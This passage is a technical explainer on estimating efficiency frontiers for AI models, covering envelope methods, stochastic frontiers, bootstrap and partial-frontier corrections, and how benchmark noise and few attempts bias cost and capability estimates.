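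Eight attempts are also too few to measure a small chance of success. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight attempts. The method then assigns a cost of $20 to a problem that a cheap model would solve in 20 attempts on average, for less than a cent in total. This error raises the estimated cost and does not average out over many problems.

Erol and colleagues simulated their sampling 10,000 times by drawing new sets of attempts from the recorded ones, and calculated a 95% interval for each estimate. On GPQA-Diamond, all ten published estimates lie below their intervals. For Llama-3.1-405B, the estimate is $10.43 and the interval runs from $12.69 to $16.77. If a model solved a question once in eight attempts, a simulated set of eight has a (7/8)⁸, or 34%, chance of containing no success, which raises the question's estimated cost from a few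 cents to the expert's fee. An interval that excludes its own estimate is a sign of bias, and the original estimates probably overstate the true costs for the same reason, since a model that can sometimes solve a question may also fail all of its real attempts. Erol and colleagues instead focus on the similar order of the models in the simulations, which they take as a sign of statistical significance.

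Multiple-choice tests expose another weakness. A model that picks one of four options at random succeeds a quarter of the time, so a correct answer takes four very cheap attempts on average. Erol and colleagues put the cost at $0.00021 per question on GPQA-Diamond, against $8.07 for o1, the best of the ten models. Their figure seems to assume a success rate of exactly one quarter. Under the eight-attempt rule that the real models faced, a guesser would miss every time on about 10% of the questions and incur the $58 fee for each, so its average cost would be about $5.80 per question, still less than o1's.

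The guesser does so well because the formula leaves out the user's cost of recognising a correct answer. If checking an answer costs $1, the guesser costs about $4 per question, because it needs four attempts per correct answer. With an average accuracy of 74% and a cost of 25 cents per attempt, o1 would cost about $1.70. Erol and colleagues suggest adding such costs, excluding guessers from the frontier, or asking each question several times with the options in a different order.

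The formula also explains why some popular techniques do not lower the cost of a correct answer. In majority voting, a model answers three or four times and submits the most common answer. Three answers triple the cost, so voting helps only if it more than triples the chance of success, which is impossible for a model that succeeds a third of the time or more. Erol and colleagues measured a 0% improvement on all six benchmarks, with both three and four votes. Self-refinement, where the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, lowered the frontier by 24.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 6.7% on BBQ but had no effect on the other four.

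Changes in the frontier over time capture only the equivalent of a Malmquist frontier shift. Old models stay in the comparison, so the lowest cost can fall but never rise. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the part of the cost that was still falling halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. These rates come from curves fitted to a handful of releases over nine months, too short a period to project them forward.

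An expected cost also hides how much the actual bill can vary. A model that charges 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time has the same cost of pass, 10 cents, as one that charges 10 cents and always succeeds. But a user of the first model has a 12% chance of still having no correct answer after 20 attempts. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this risk. Their formula also has no term for the error from estimating R with only eight attempts, or for the other sources of noise in a benchmark score.

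## How noise distorts an envelope, and the corrections

An envelope has no noise term, so luck in the scores that define it counts as best practice. Suppose ten models cost the same to run and each has a true score of 50% on a test with 300 questions. All ten should have an efficiency of 1. But their measured scores differ by chance, with a standard error of 2.9 points, and the envelope passes through the highest one, which is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, at 54.4%. The average model then has an efficiency of about 50/54.4, or 0.92, and the unluckiest has about 0.84.

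The distortion grows with the number of models compared. With 100 equal models, the best score would average 57.2% and the average efficiency would be 0.87. If the ten models had different costs, a free disposal hull would compare each one only with cheaper models, and the average efficiency would be 0.94. If they had equal costs but the test had 1,200 questions, the average efficiency would be 0.96.

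Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, give an approximation for the expected best score of L equally good models after G runs each:

expected maximum ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln L/G)

Here μ is the true score and σ is the standard deviation of a single run. The formula overstates the bias for small groups (2.15 standard errors for ten models, instead of the exact 1.54), but it shows that the bias grows very slowly with the number of models and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. More runs don't reduce the part of the bias that comes from the draw of questions.

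Lucky scores also distort the measured efficiency of models that really are inefficient. In the five-model example, B scores 50% for $2 and E scores 40% for $3. Suppose B's true score is 44% and the other six points, about two standard errors on a 300-question test, are luck.

| Envelope | E's efficiency with B at 50% | E's efficiency with B at 44% |
|---|---|---|
| Free disposal hull | 0.80 | 0.91 |
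| Variable returns | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Constant returns | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The free disposal hull compares E with B alone, so removing B's six points of luck lowers the boundary at $3 by the full six points. Under variable returns, E is compared with a mixture that is half B, and the boundary falls by three. Constant returns scale B up by half, so the boundary falls by nine. They also spread the error to every other model, because B has the best ratio of score to cost. The efficiency of D, which costs four times as much as B, rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Luck in E's own score affects only E's efficiency.

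### Without noise, the envelope is too low

Without noise, the envelope would err in the opposite direction and be too low. Suppose that best practice at some cost is 70% and that models fall short of it by anything from 0 to 20 points, all equally likely. The best of ten models then falls short by 1.8 points on average, so the envelope lies at 68.2%. A model that scores 60% appears to have an efficiency of 0.88, but its true efficiency is 0.86.

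*Model Capacity Frontier* (Zhao, Li and Shirado, 2026) estimates frontiers of simulation models by trying many configurations of a crowd simulation, and it describes both errors. Testing too few configurations makes the estimated frontier conservative, and noisy evaluation makes it optimistic. The table adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.9 points to the example above.

| Models tested | Average height of the envelope, no noise | Average height, with noise |
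|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| 100 | 69.8% | 73.8% |

With ten models the two errors nearly cancel, but only by coincidence. With 100 models the envelope is almost 4 points too high. Adding models therefore eventually makes an envelope less accurate when the scores are noisy, although it helps when they are exact. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting how many configurations and random seeds (repeated runs) are behind each frontier, because a reader needs both numbers to judge which error is larger.

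The error from a small sample shrinks slowly when there are several inputs. With one output and p inputs, it falls in proportion to n^(−2/(p+2)) for a convex envelope and n^(−1/(p+1)) for the free disposal hull, where n is the number of models. Using ten times as many models divides the error of a convex envelope by 4.6 with one input but only 2.2 with four, and that of the free disposal hull by 3.2 and 1.6.

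### The bootstrap of Simar and Wilson

A bootstrap repeats an estimate on simulated data, for which the analyst knows the right answer, and uses the typical error there to correct the original. Simar and Wilson (1995), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Efficiency Scores*, adapted it to envelopes. Their version measures how far a unit could cut its inputs, and for models with a single cost it works as follows:

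1. Fit the envelope and calculate each model's efficiency. Under variable returns, E has 0.56 in this orientation and the other four models have 1.00.
2. Multiply each model's cost by its efficiency, which moves it onto the envelope. E's cost falls from $3 to $1.67.
3. Draw an efficiency at random from the whole list for each model and divide its best-practice cost by it. If B draws E's 0.56, its simulated cost is $3.60.
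4. Fit a new envelope to the simulated models and measure the real model against it.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times and average the results.

The simulated envelope cannot extend beyond the original one, just as an envelope without noise cannot extend beyond the true frontier. The average gap between the simulated and original efficiencies therefore estimates the original's bias. If E's efficiency is 0.56 and its simulated efficiencies average 0.62, the estimated bias is 0.06 and the corrected efficiency is 2 × 0.56 − 0.62, or 0.50. The spread of the simulated values, shifted to correct for the bias, gives a confidence interval.

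Simar and Wilson considered a simpler scheme that resamples whole units, but some of its samples would lack the highest-scoring unit, and the envelope would then have no value at that unit's output. Drawing from the raw list of efficiencies places too many simulated units exactly on the boundary, because an envelope always rates some units at exactly 1. The smooth bootstrap avoids this by drawing from a smoothed version of the list.

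The simulated data contain inefficiency but no noise. Wilson and Simar (1995), in *Bootstrap estimation for nonparametric efficiency estimates*, assume that estimated efficiencies vary only because the sample gives an imperfect picture of the true frontier. When scores are noisy, the correction can make the estimates worse. For the ten equal models, the best score in the simulated samples averages about 53.8%, compared with 54.4% in the original data. The bootstrap therefore places the true frontier above 54.4% and lowers the average efficiency from 0.92 to 0.91, further from the true value of 1.

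An analyst can instead address noise directly by resampling the questions. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* for methods that shorten a model's written reasoning. They plotted variants of the open model Qwen3-8B by average reasoning length and score, resampled the questions 10,000 times, and recomputed the frontier each time. On FaithEval, which tests whether models admit that a text doesn't answer a question, the frontier had exactly the same members as the original in 95.3% of the resamples. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, the members were the same in only 30.8%.

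A near tie in the HarmBench scores probably explains this. The original frontier consists of the unmodified model and a method called TokenSkip. Another variant produced longer outputs than TokenSkip and responded safely to one fewer request, so a slightly different set of questions would often put it on the frontier. The two original members still appeared in 91.2% and 99.8% of the bootstrap draws. This kind of bootstrap shows which frontier positions are fragile, but it does not remove the bias that comes from taking the maximum. It treats the observed scores as the true ones, so a model that was lucky on the original questions keeps that advantage in most of the draws.

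Splitting the questions removes the bias of the maximum. An analyst picks the best of the ten equal models on 150 questions and scores it on the other 150, where its expected score is 50%. Choosing on only half the questions is noisier, so when models really differ, the selected one is sometimes not the best and the estimated frontier is a little too low.

### Partial frontiers

A partial frontier limits the influence of any single score by allowing a few models to lie above the boundary. The order-m frontier, which Catherine Cazals, Jean-Pierre Florens and Léopold Simar proposed in 2002, replaces the best available score with the expected best score among m randomly chosen models. To evaluate a model, the analyst draws m models, with replacement, from those that cost no more, and averages the highest score over all possible draws.

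For E in the five-model example, the eligible models are A (20%), E itself (40%) and B (50%). With m = 2, the best of the two draws is B with probability 5/9, E with probability 3/9 and A with probability 1/9. The expected best score is 43.3%, so E's efficiency is 0.92. If B's score falls by six points, the boundary falls by 5/9 of that, or 3.3 points, rather than the full six on the free disposal hull.

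For the ten equal models, an order-3 frontier lies at about 52.2% and the average efficiency is 0.96. The luckiest model has an efficiency of about 1.04, since the method allows values above 1. The frontier approaches the free disposal hull as m grows, and equals the average score of the eligible models when m = 1. The data don't determine the right m. An analyst who chooses m to match an expected amount of noise is making an assumption about noise, even though the method has no noise term.

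A quantile frontier sets the boundary at the score that a fixed share of models, such as 2%, exceeds. Unlike the maximum, this score doesn't keep rising as more models are added. With 1,000 models that all have a true score of 50%, the best observed score averages 59.4%. The 98th percentile is about 55.9%, and it stays about the same with 100,000 models.

But 55.9% is still above 50%. A quantile frontier protects against a few extreme scores, but when every score is noisy, it includes a constant amount of that noise. In the running example of the composed-error model, about a fifth of models score above the true frontier, so the frontier is at about the 80th percentile. The 98th percentile is about 0.4 log-odds higher, equivalent to roughly three times the compute. No fixed quantile is right in general, because the true frontier's percentile depends on how much of the scatter is noise.

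### A capability boundary against training compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the 0.98 quantile of scores on the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks as a function of the compute used to train the underlying base model. They used existing results for about 5,000 models, mostly from that leaderboard, and tested about 2,400 more themselves.

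The method is quantile regression. Least squares penalises errors above and below the line equally, but the pinball loss used here weights them differently. With a quantile of 0.98, a model one point above the boundary adds 0.98 to the loss and a model one point below adds 0.02. Raising the boundary slightly therefore saves 0.98 for each model above it and costs 0.02 for each model below. The two balance when 2% of models are above. The boundary itself is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, which can only rise and levels off at a ceiling:

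boundary = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, and a and b set the position and steepness. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on MATH Level 5.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for using a quantile instead of the best score at each level of compute. First, the number of models varies greatly between levels, and the expected maximum rises with that number even if the models are no better. Second, a quantile can be tested, since about 2% of new models should exceed it. Third, some top scores are suspicious. A one-billion-parameter model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. An envelope would pass through the 83%. The researchers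 did not investigate the cause, but an improvement that works in general would normally show up in several models.

The boundary was fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models that exceeded it was within 2 percentage points of the 2% target. That is a loose match, because the share could be anywhere from zero to twice the target. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. On MATH Level 5, more models than expected exceeded the boundary, which suggests that training methods for mathematics were improving quickly.

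The thousands of scores contain less information about compute than one might expect, because every model fine-tuned from the same base has the same recorded compute. Only 26 base models appear at least ten times in any one period. An error in the compute figure of one popular base model shifts a hundred or more points together. The 98th percentile of 20 models is nearly the same as their maximum, so it gives little protection against outliers at compute levels with few models. At those levels, the protection has to come from the smooth curve, which combines evidence across levels.

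The study also tested for contamination. If scores on two mathematics benchmarks both follow S-shaped curves in compute, their log-odds should be roughly linearly related. The researchers used a regression to predict models' log-odds scores on AIME 2025, a contest held in February 2025, from their log-odds scores on the older MATH-500, and added a term for models released after the contest. Only those models could have trained on its questions, so a positive term would suggest contamination. Across 90 models the term was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and Zhang and colleagues don't rule out a modest effect. The test also can't easily separate contamination from progress, since later models may have improved more on hard contest problems than on the easier ones in MATH-500.

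The boundary estimates the score a competitive developer can expect from a given budget, as it was designed to. It is less suitable as f(x) for measuring inefficiency, because a model's distance from the 0.98 quantile combines its inefficiency, its own noise and the luck of the models near the top, and the method does not separate them.

### An envelope with a noise term

Stochastic non-smooth envelopment of data (StoNED) combines the flexible shape of an envelope with the composed error, v − u, of stochastic frontier analysis. In *Stochastic non-smooth envelopment of data*, Kuosmanen and Kortelainen (2010) estimate the model in two stages.

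The first stage finds the average performance curve. Among all curves that rise with the input and never become steeper, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. No formula for the curve is necessary. In the five-model example, ordered by cost, the scores are 20% (A), 50% (B), 40% (E), 70% (C) and 80% (D). They break the shape rule, because the score falls from B to E and then climbs steeply to C. The best curve that satisfies the rule replaces these three with a straight line:

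| Model | Cost | Score | Fitted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 20% | 20.0% | 0.0 |
| B | $2 | 50% | 43.3% | +6.7 |
| E | $3 | 40% | 53.3% | −13.3 |
| C | $4 | 70% | 63.3% | +6.7 |
| D | $8 | 80% | 80.0% | 0.0 |

The second stage applies the skewness calculation from the composed-error model to the residuals. Their third moment is −356, which for a half-normal u implies σu = 11.8 points and an average inefficiency of 9.4 points. The remaining variance gives σv = 1.7 points. The frontier is the fitted curve raised by 9.4 points, so it reaches 62.7% at $3. E's estimated inefficiency is about 22 points.

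Five models are far too few for StoNED's second stage. If B's score falls by six points, the frontier at $3 falls by 3.4, slightly more than the variable-returns envelope does, because the skewness changes too. Like stochastic frontier analysis, StoNED needs a large sample and has trouble when the residuals are skewed the wrong way. Its advantage is that all the data shape the frontier, whereas a few extreme models determine an envelope.

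Both older methods are special cases of this model. If the noise is zero, it becomes data envelopment analysis with one output, and if the analyst fixes a formula for the curve, it becomes stochastic frontier analysis. Kuosmanen and Kortelainen note that the assumed distribution of u affects the height of the frontier and the size of the estimated inefficiencies, but not the shape of the frontier or the ranking of the units. They consider it more serious to assume that inefficiency has the same spread at every level of input. If small developers vary more in efficiency than large ones, both the shape and the ranking will be biased.

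Because of the shape rule, an analyst using StoNED should also enter plain compute rather than its logarithm. Scores follow an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, and the lower half of an S-curve becomes steeper, which the rule forbids. With a slope of 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, the odds of a correct answer grow with compute to the power of 0.34. The score therefore rises ever more slowly with plain compute from the start, which the rule allows.

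*Stochastic non-convex envelopment of data* (Keshvari and Kuosmanen, 2013) drops the rule and uses isotonic regression, which requires only that the curve never falls. In the example, it would replace the scores of B and E with their average, 45%, and leave the other three unchanged. The result is a staircase through the middle of the data, the free disposal hull's counterpart for noisy data. Like the hull, it suits training compute better than a convex method does.

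### The best of many runs

The Capability Frontier, by Fowler and colleagues, addresses the opposite concern, that ordinary benchmark scores are too low. They ran 21 models ten times on every question of 16 benchmarks and asked what a user could achieve by choosing the right model for each question. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which builds software for choosing between models, so they have an interest in a high estimate.

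The reference point is an oracle, a hypothetical selector that knows each model's true chance of success on each question. The bias of the maximum is severe here because the best model is picked separately for each question, from only ten attempts per model. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance on every question, so choosing between them gains nothing. The luckiest of the 21 will still succeed in 7.9 of its ten attempts on average, so a naive calculation would put the oracle's score at 79%.

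Fowler and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. The first was to calculate the naive figure for different numbers of attempts and extrapolate to infinitely many. In the example, the naive figure is 89% with five attempts and 79% with ten. If the bias falls with the square root of the number of attempts (an exponent of 0.5), a curve through these two points settles at 54%, close to the true 50%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed exponent. Their simulations produced exponents from 0.25 to 0.75, and those two extremes would give 23% and 64%. They also found that the simple curve fits reliably only from about 50 attempts, so with ten they used a more flexible one.

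The other correction is a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. It estimates the chance of success from all the data, so a lucky streak on one question counts for less. The researchers checked both methods on simulated data with known answers. An independent check would choose the AI model for each question using five of its attempts and score it on the other five. On average, that score cannot exceed the true oracle score, so it would provide a lower bound, with the naive figure as the upper bound.

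The corrections lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy fell more, from 53.6% to 49.1%. The bias was larger for cost. The naive oracle appeared to cost 5.4 cents per question, but the corrected figure was 8.3 cents.

| Method of choosing | Average accuracy | Average cost per question | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
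| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | $0.17 | – |
| Oracle picks one model per question | 88.8% | $0.08 | 54% |
| One attempt by every model, perfect judge | 91.7% | $0.93 | 66% |
| Ten attempts by every model, perfect judge | 95.2% | $9.34 | 82% |

The percentages in the last column are equally weighted averages of the error reductions on the 16 benchmarks. Going from 97.4% to 99.5% on a Python test removes 80% of the errors, while going from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 removes 14%. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which removes 36% of the average errors, so the 54% average partly reflects large relative gains on tests that were already nearly solved.

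The abstract presents both 54% and 82% as comparisons at matched cost. This is fair for the 54%, since the oracle costs about half as much as the best single model, but wrong for the 82%, which takes 210 attempts per question and costs about 55 times as much. Fowler and colleagues do say that this version is wasteful and assumes a free judge that is never wrong. They expect that stopping at the first correct answer would cut the cost considerably.

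The 82% also changes the meaning of a score. Suppose model X always solves the same half of a benchmark's questions, and model Y has a 50% chance on every question. Both have an expected score of 50%. On a 300-question test, X scores 50% on every run, while Y's score varies with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A composed-error model puts that variation in the noise term v and treats the two models as equally good. If each model instead gets ten attempts per question and a perfect judge picks the best one, the variation counts as capability, and Y scores 99.9% while X still scores 50%.

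Each reading suits a different use. Y is much more capable than X for a programmer who can run it until a complete set of automated tests passes, or for a mathematician who can check proofs by computer. The attempts cost money, so they belong in the input x, as they do in Erol and colleagues' cost of a correct answer. A patient who asks one medical question and cannot check the answer gets Y's 50% accuracy. The score on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, rises from 70.5% to 96.6% with ten attempts and a perfect judge, but someone who could easily recognise the right result would rarely need to ask a model.

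A judge that makes mistakes limits the gain from repeated attempts, however many the model gets. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and the judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The probability that the first accepted answer is correct is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.045), or 69%, and more attempts cannot raise it.

Random guessing makes this measure unreliable on multiple-choice tests, as it does the cost of a correct answer. Both versions with a judge score 100% on GPQA Diamond, but 21 random guesses at a question with the usual four options would include the right answer 99.8% of the time. On open-ended tasks such as programming, random attempts almost never succeed, so a correct answer in any run is evidence of ability.

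Part of v is not capability under either reading, because a user can repeat an attempt but cannot redraw the benchmark's questions or retrain the model with better luck. Comparing how efficiently developers use compute also requires the same number of attempts for every model. Otherwise the model with the most runs gets the highest boundary, for the same reason that the largest group of equal models produces the best score.

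## Comparing the two approaches on assumptions and evidence

The two families of methods can give different efficiency estimates from the same scores, inputs and number of attempts because they make different assumptions. The table compares their basic versions.

| | Stochastic frontier analysis | Data envelopment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the frontier | A formula chosen in advance, such as a straight line in log-odds and log compute | Any shape that never falls as inputs grow, usually with convexity and a returns-to-scale assumption |
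| Distribution of inefficiency | Half-normal, exponential or similar | No assumption |
| Noise | A symmetric term, usually normal | None, so the whole gap counts as inefficiency |
| Sample size | Hundreds of models if skewness has to separate noise from inefficiency, fewer if reruns measure the noise | Runs on a handful of models but then rates most of them efficient; with noisy scores, more models push the boundary too high |
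| Several outputs | Needs a single index or a more complex equation | One more constraint for each output |
| Outliers | The noise term absorbs part of a freak score, but a few such scores can reverse the skewness | One lucky score can set the boundary |
| Uncertainty for a single model | An interval for u, often a wide one | None from the linear program; the standard bootstrap leaves out noise |

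### The case for each family

The main argument for stochastic frontier analysis is that scores contain luck, and a lucky score shouldn't define best practice. The method also estimates how much of the scatter is luck. Critics object that nobody knows the formula of the frontier or the distribution of inefficiency, so the split between noise and inefficiency depends on guesses.

Defenders of the approach with a noise term can reply that the assumed distribution of inefficiency affects the estimated sizes of the inefficiencies much more than their ranking. Analysts can replace the formula with a flexible curve, and use reruns to measure part of what they would otherwise infer from skewness. Leaving out the noise term also requires an assumption, that the noise is zero, and the ten repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified contradict it.

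Data envelopment analysis has the advantage of comparing configurations with real competitors. If a configuration has an efficiency of 0.80 on the free disposal hull, the analyst can name another that scored higher at no greater cost. The method also handles several benchmarks at once without fixed weights. The main objection is that it counts bad luck as inefficiency.

The best argument for leaving out a noise term is that AI evaluators, unlike farmers, can reduce noise by using more questions and more runs. If scores vary by half a point and the gaps between models are ten points, the missing term does little harm. This argument is convincing when the input is the cost of a test run, which the evaluator knows exactly. It is much weaker when the input is training compute, because reruns leave much of the noise in place.

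### Simulations with known inefficiency

Simulated data can show which method comes closer to the truth, because the researcher sets the true efficiency of every unit. In an early example from 1993, Banker, Gadh and Gorr compared data envelopment analysis with corrected least squares, which raises an average line to form a frontier.

Badunenko, Henderson and Kumbhakar (2011), in *When, Where and How to Perform Efficiency Estimation*, compared more modern versions of both approaches. Their stochastic method fits a smooth average curve without assuming a formula for its shape, then splits the residuals as in the half-normal model. Their envelope uses a bootstrap to correct the bias from small samples. They simulated units that turn two inputs into one output, with normal noise and half-normal inefficiency, and drew 2,000 samples for each combination of sample size and λ, the ratio of the inefficiency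 scale σu to the noise scale σv.

The table shows the share of pairs each method ranked in the right order, converted from Kendall's tau. Guessing would get 50%. In each column, the first figure is for the stochastic frontier and the second for the envelope.

| λ | Units | Pairs in the right order | Typical error in efficiency | True values inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 88% / 80% | 0.013 / 0.005 | 92% / 72% |
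| 5 | 200 | 90% / 87% | 0.015 / 0.006 | 94% / 49% |
| 1 | 50 | 73% / 68% | 0.020 / 0.032 | 92% / 34% |
| 1 | 200 | 73% / 71% | 0.012 / 0.062 | 96% / 16% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 56% / 54% | 0.038 / 0.058 | 78% / 22% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 56% / 55% | 0.028 / 0.083 | 88% / 9% |

The ratio λ affects the accuracy of the ranking far more than the number of units does. Raising λ from 0.2 to 5 increases the share of correct pairs by at least 26 points for either method, while quadrupling the number of units increases it by at most 7 points. At λ = 0.2, both rankings are little better than guessing.

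The stochastic frontier ranks units slightly better in every row, even at λ = 5, where the envelope's efficiency estimates are more accurate. When noise is large, the envelope's estimates get worse as the sample grows, because more units mean more lucky scores near the boundary. Its ranking still improves with sample size, probably because a boundary that is too high lowers every unit's estimated efficiency by a similar amount.

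The design favours the stochastic frontier in two ways. The true inefficiency follows the half-normal distribution that the method assumes, and the researchers replaced every sample that had the wrong skewness with a new draw. At λ = 0.2, nearly half of all samples have the wrong skewness, so the results there describe only the other half. When the researchers kept such samples, the method rated nearly every unit in them as perfectly efficient. The envelope was also at a disadvantage, because its bootstrap correction assumes that there is no noise.

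Badunenko and colleagues also varied the assumptions of their simulations. Without noise, the envelope clearly performed better. An exponential distribution of inefficiency gave nearly the same results as the half-normal, and a distribution concentrated more tightly near zero made both methods perform worse. Different production functions and decreasing returns to scale changed the results little.

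Andor and Hesse (2014), in *The StoNED age*, added StoNED, the envelope with a noise term, to the comparison. Without noise, the two older methods still performed best. With noise, a version of StoNED that estimates the split between inefficiency and noise by a form of maximum likelihood was a promising alternative to the stochastic frontier. The results of any such comparison depend on the conditions simulated. Andor, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) address this with a meta-analysis of their own simulations, using a regression to relate the results to features of the design.

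### Finding the ratio before choosing a method

Based on their results, Badunenko and colleagues recommend estimating λ with the stochastic frontier before choosing a method. If λ is large, the envelope is the better choice. If it is near 1, the stochastic frontier is better for most units and the envelope for the most efficient ones. If it is small, they advise against estimating efficiency with either method.

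The rule's weak point is its first step, estimating λ. In their simulations with 50 units, the median estimate was about 1.2 when the true λ was 0.2 and about 1.5 when it was 1, so an analyst could hardly use it to tell a hopeless case from a workable one. With 200 units, the median estimate for a true λ of 0.2 was still about 0.8. Part of this error comes from discarding samples with the wrong skewness, because those samples would have given estimates near zero.

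For language models, an analyst can instead calculate part of the noise. At a score of 50%, randomly sampling n questions gives a standard error of 2/√n in log-odds. The table combines this error with the invented inefficiency scale of 0.4 from the running example.

| Comparison | σv (log-odds) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost as input, 1,000 questions | 0.06 | 6.3 |
| Running cost as input, 100 questions | 0.20 | 2.0 |
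| Training compute as input, figures typically off by a factor of 2.4 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The envelope suits the first row, and the stochastic frontier suits the last. All three ratios are upper limits because other sources of noise, such as a model happening to be strong in the areas tested, would lower them.

Badunenko and colleagues also applied both methods to three real datasets.

| Data | Units | Estimated λ | Median efficiency, stochastic frontier | Median efficiency, envelope | Rank correlation |
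|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power plants | 81 | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Norwegian forest owners | 3,249 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.38 | −0.79 |
| US manufacturing industries | 473 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The two methods agree on the level and order of the power plants, but their rankings of the forest owners are nearly reversed. Noise alone wouldn't reverse a ranking, so the methods must have fitted very different frontiers. One possible cause is a returns-to-scale assumption that doesn't suit forests of very different sizes. With λ near 1, the rule would use the stochastic frontier for most owners and the envelope for the best, but the two methods disagree about who the best owners are.

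In the manufacturing data, the stochastic frontier found practically no inefficiency and gave every industry an efficiency of 0.9998, to four decimal places. Its ranking depends on differences too small to show at that precision, yet it correlates at 0.76 with the envelope's ranking. Both methods start from the same outputs, so a unit whose output is high by luck ranks high in both. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the differences in efficiency are real.

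### How much convexity discards

Most envelopes assume convexity. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) provides data that can be used to check how much error this assumption introduces for AI models. It collects 117 published frontiers, with 2,259 measurements in all, that relate a model's error rate to a resource such as latency, parameters, training compute or energy. The models on these frontiers are Pareto-efficient, so a free disposal hull would rate them all fully efficient.

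Ignatov asks which of them a user could ever prefer. The user puts a price on the resource and picks the model with the highest value of:

−ln(error) − price × ln(resource)

The penalty on resource use sets how much each doubling of the resource must cut errors. At a penalty of 0.7, a doubling must cut errors by 1 − 2^(−0.7), or 38%. Each model's value is a linear function of the penalty, so the models that are best at some penalty are those whose lines form the upper edge when all the lines are plotted together. These models are also the corners of the convex envelope in log-error and log-resource coordinates.

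On the median frontier, 62.5% of the Pareto-efficient models were not the best choice at any price. A convex envelope in these coordinates would rate most of those models inefficient, although no single model beats them.

The first four models of the earlier five-model example show how this happens. Each costs twice as much as the one before.

| Step | Cost | Error rate | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
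| A to B | $1 to $2 | 80% to 50% | 37.5% |
| B to C | $2 to $4 | 50% to 30% | 40% |
| C to D | $4 to $8 | 30% to 20% | 33% |

Users who demand less than a 40% cut from each doubling prefer C to B, and users who demand more than 37.5% prefer A to B. Every user is in at least one of these groups, so nobody chooses B. Yet when cost is measured in dollars and score in percent, B lies on the convex envelope and has the best ratio of score to cost.

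The 62.5% share therefore applies to logarithmic coordinates, not to an envelope of plain costs and scores. Assuming convexity is realistic for plain costs and scores when the input is running cost, because splitting the questions between two models averages their costs and error rates, but not their logarithms.

Noise probably accounts for some of the discarded models. If B had scored 51.1% instead of 50%, it would be the best choice at some prices, and a 300-question test can't resolve a difference of 1.1 points. If the frontier were exactly straight in logarithmic coordinates, every model would tie at one price, and the slightest noise would break the tie and leave only a few models as corners.

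In Ignatov's data, the model selected also depends heavily on the selection rule. On the 96 frontiers with a single resource, eight rules that need no fitted curve selected a median of five different models per frontier. The selected model that used the most of the resource typically used 19 times as much as the one that used the least. One rule in current use selected a different model on 94 of the 96 frontiers when the unit of the resource changed, for example from seconds to milliseconds.

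### An error floor that isn't there

Parametric curves have a comparable weakness. A common formula for error as a function of a resource t is:

error = floor + β × t^(−α)

The floor is the error that would remain no matter how much of the resource a developer used. The highest score the frontier can reach is one minus the floor, so the floor affects every estimate of best practice for large models.

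Ignatov fitted this formula to simulated frontiers whose true floor was zero, with the same number of models and range of resources as the median published frontier. The fitted floors were still above zero, ranging from 0.98 to 0.01 of the error depending on an index of the frontier's shape. At an index of 0.10, the fitted floor was 0.96 of the error, which is also the median share in fits to the published frontiers.

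Suppose the best model gets 20% of the questions wrong and the fitted floor on the error rate is 96% of that, or 19.2%. Under the fitted curve, no model can score above 80.8%, even if the true limit is 100%. The largest models would then look close to best practice, because the frontier leaves them almost no room to improve. A developer that wasted half the compute of its largest run could receive an efficiency near 1.

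A good fit doesn't establish the limit, because several curves can agree within the range of resources tested and disagree about the limit. Ignatov tested a different curve with the same number of parameters and found nearly the same accuracy on models left out of the fit, with a median relative error of 2.57% against 2.60%.

The straight line in log-odds used earlier has no floor, and it approaches 100% as compute grows. That is an assumption too, and faulty questions alone can make it false. An analyst can rely less on either formula by measuring inefficiency only at compute levels with models both above and below them.

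### Ten equal models in a composed-error model

The ten equal models from the previous section, each with a true score of 50% on 300 questions, are a simple test for the composed-error model. They all cost the same, so the frontier is a single number. Their scores differ only because of noise, which has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so any inefficiency the composed-error model finds is false.

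Noise is symmetric, so in about half of all samples the ten scores have the wrong skewness, and the composed-error model correctly estimates zero inefficiency. In the other half, the lower tail is longer by chance, and the skewness calculation treats the difference as inefficiency. The estimates are then about 3.1 points for σu (inefficiency) and 1.9 for σv (noise), when the true values are 0 and 2.9. The average estimated inefficiency in these samples is about 2.5 points, which puts the estimated frontier at 52.5% and the average estimated efficiency at 0.95.

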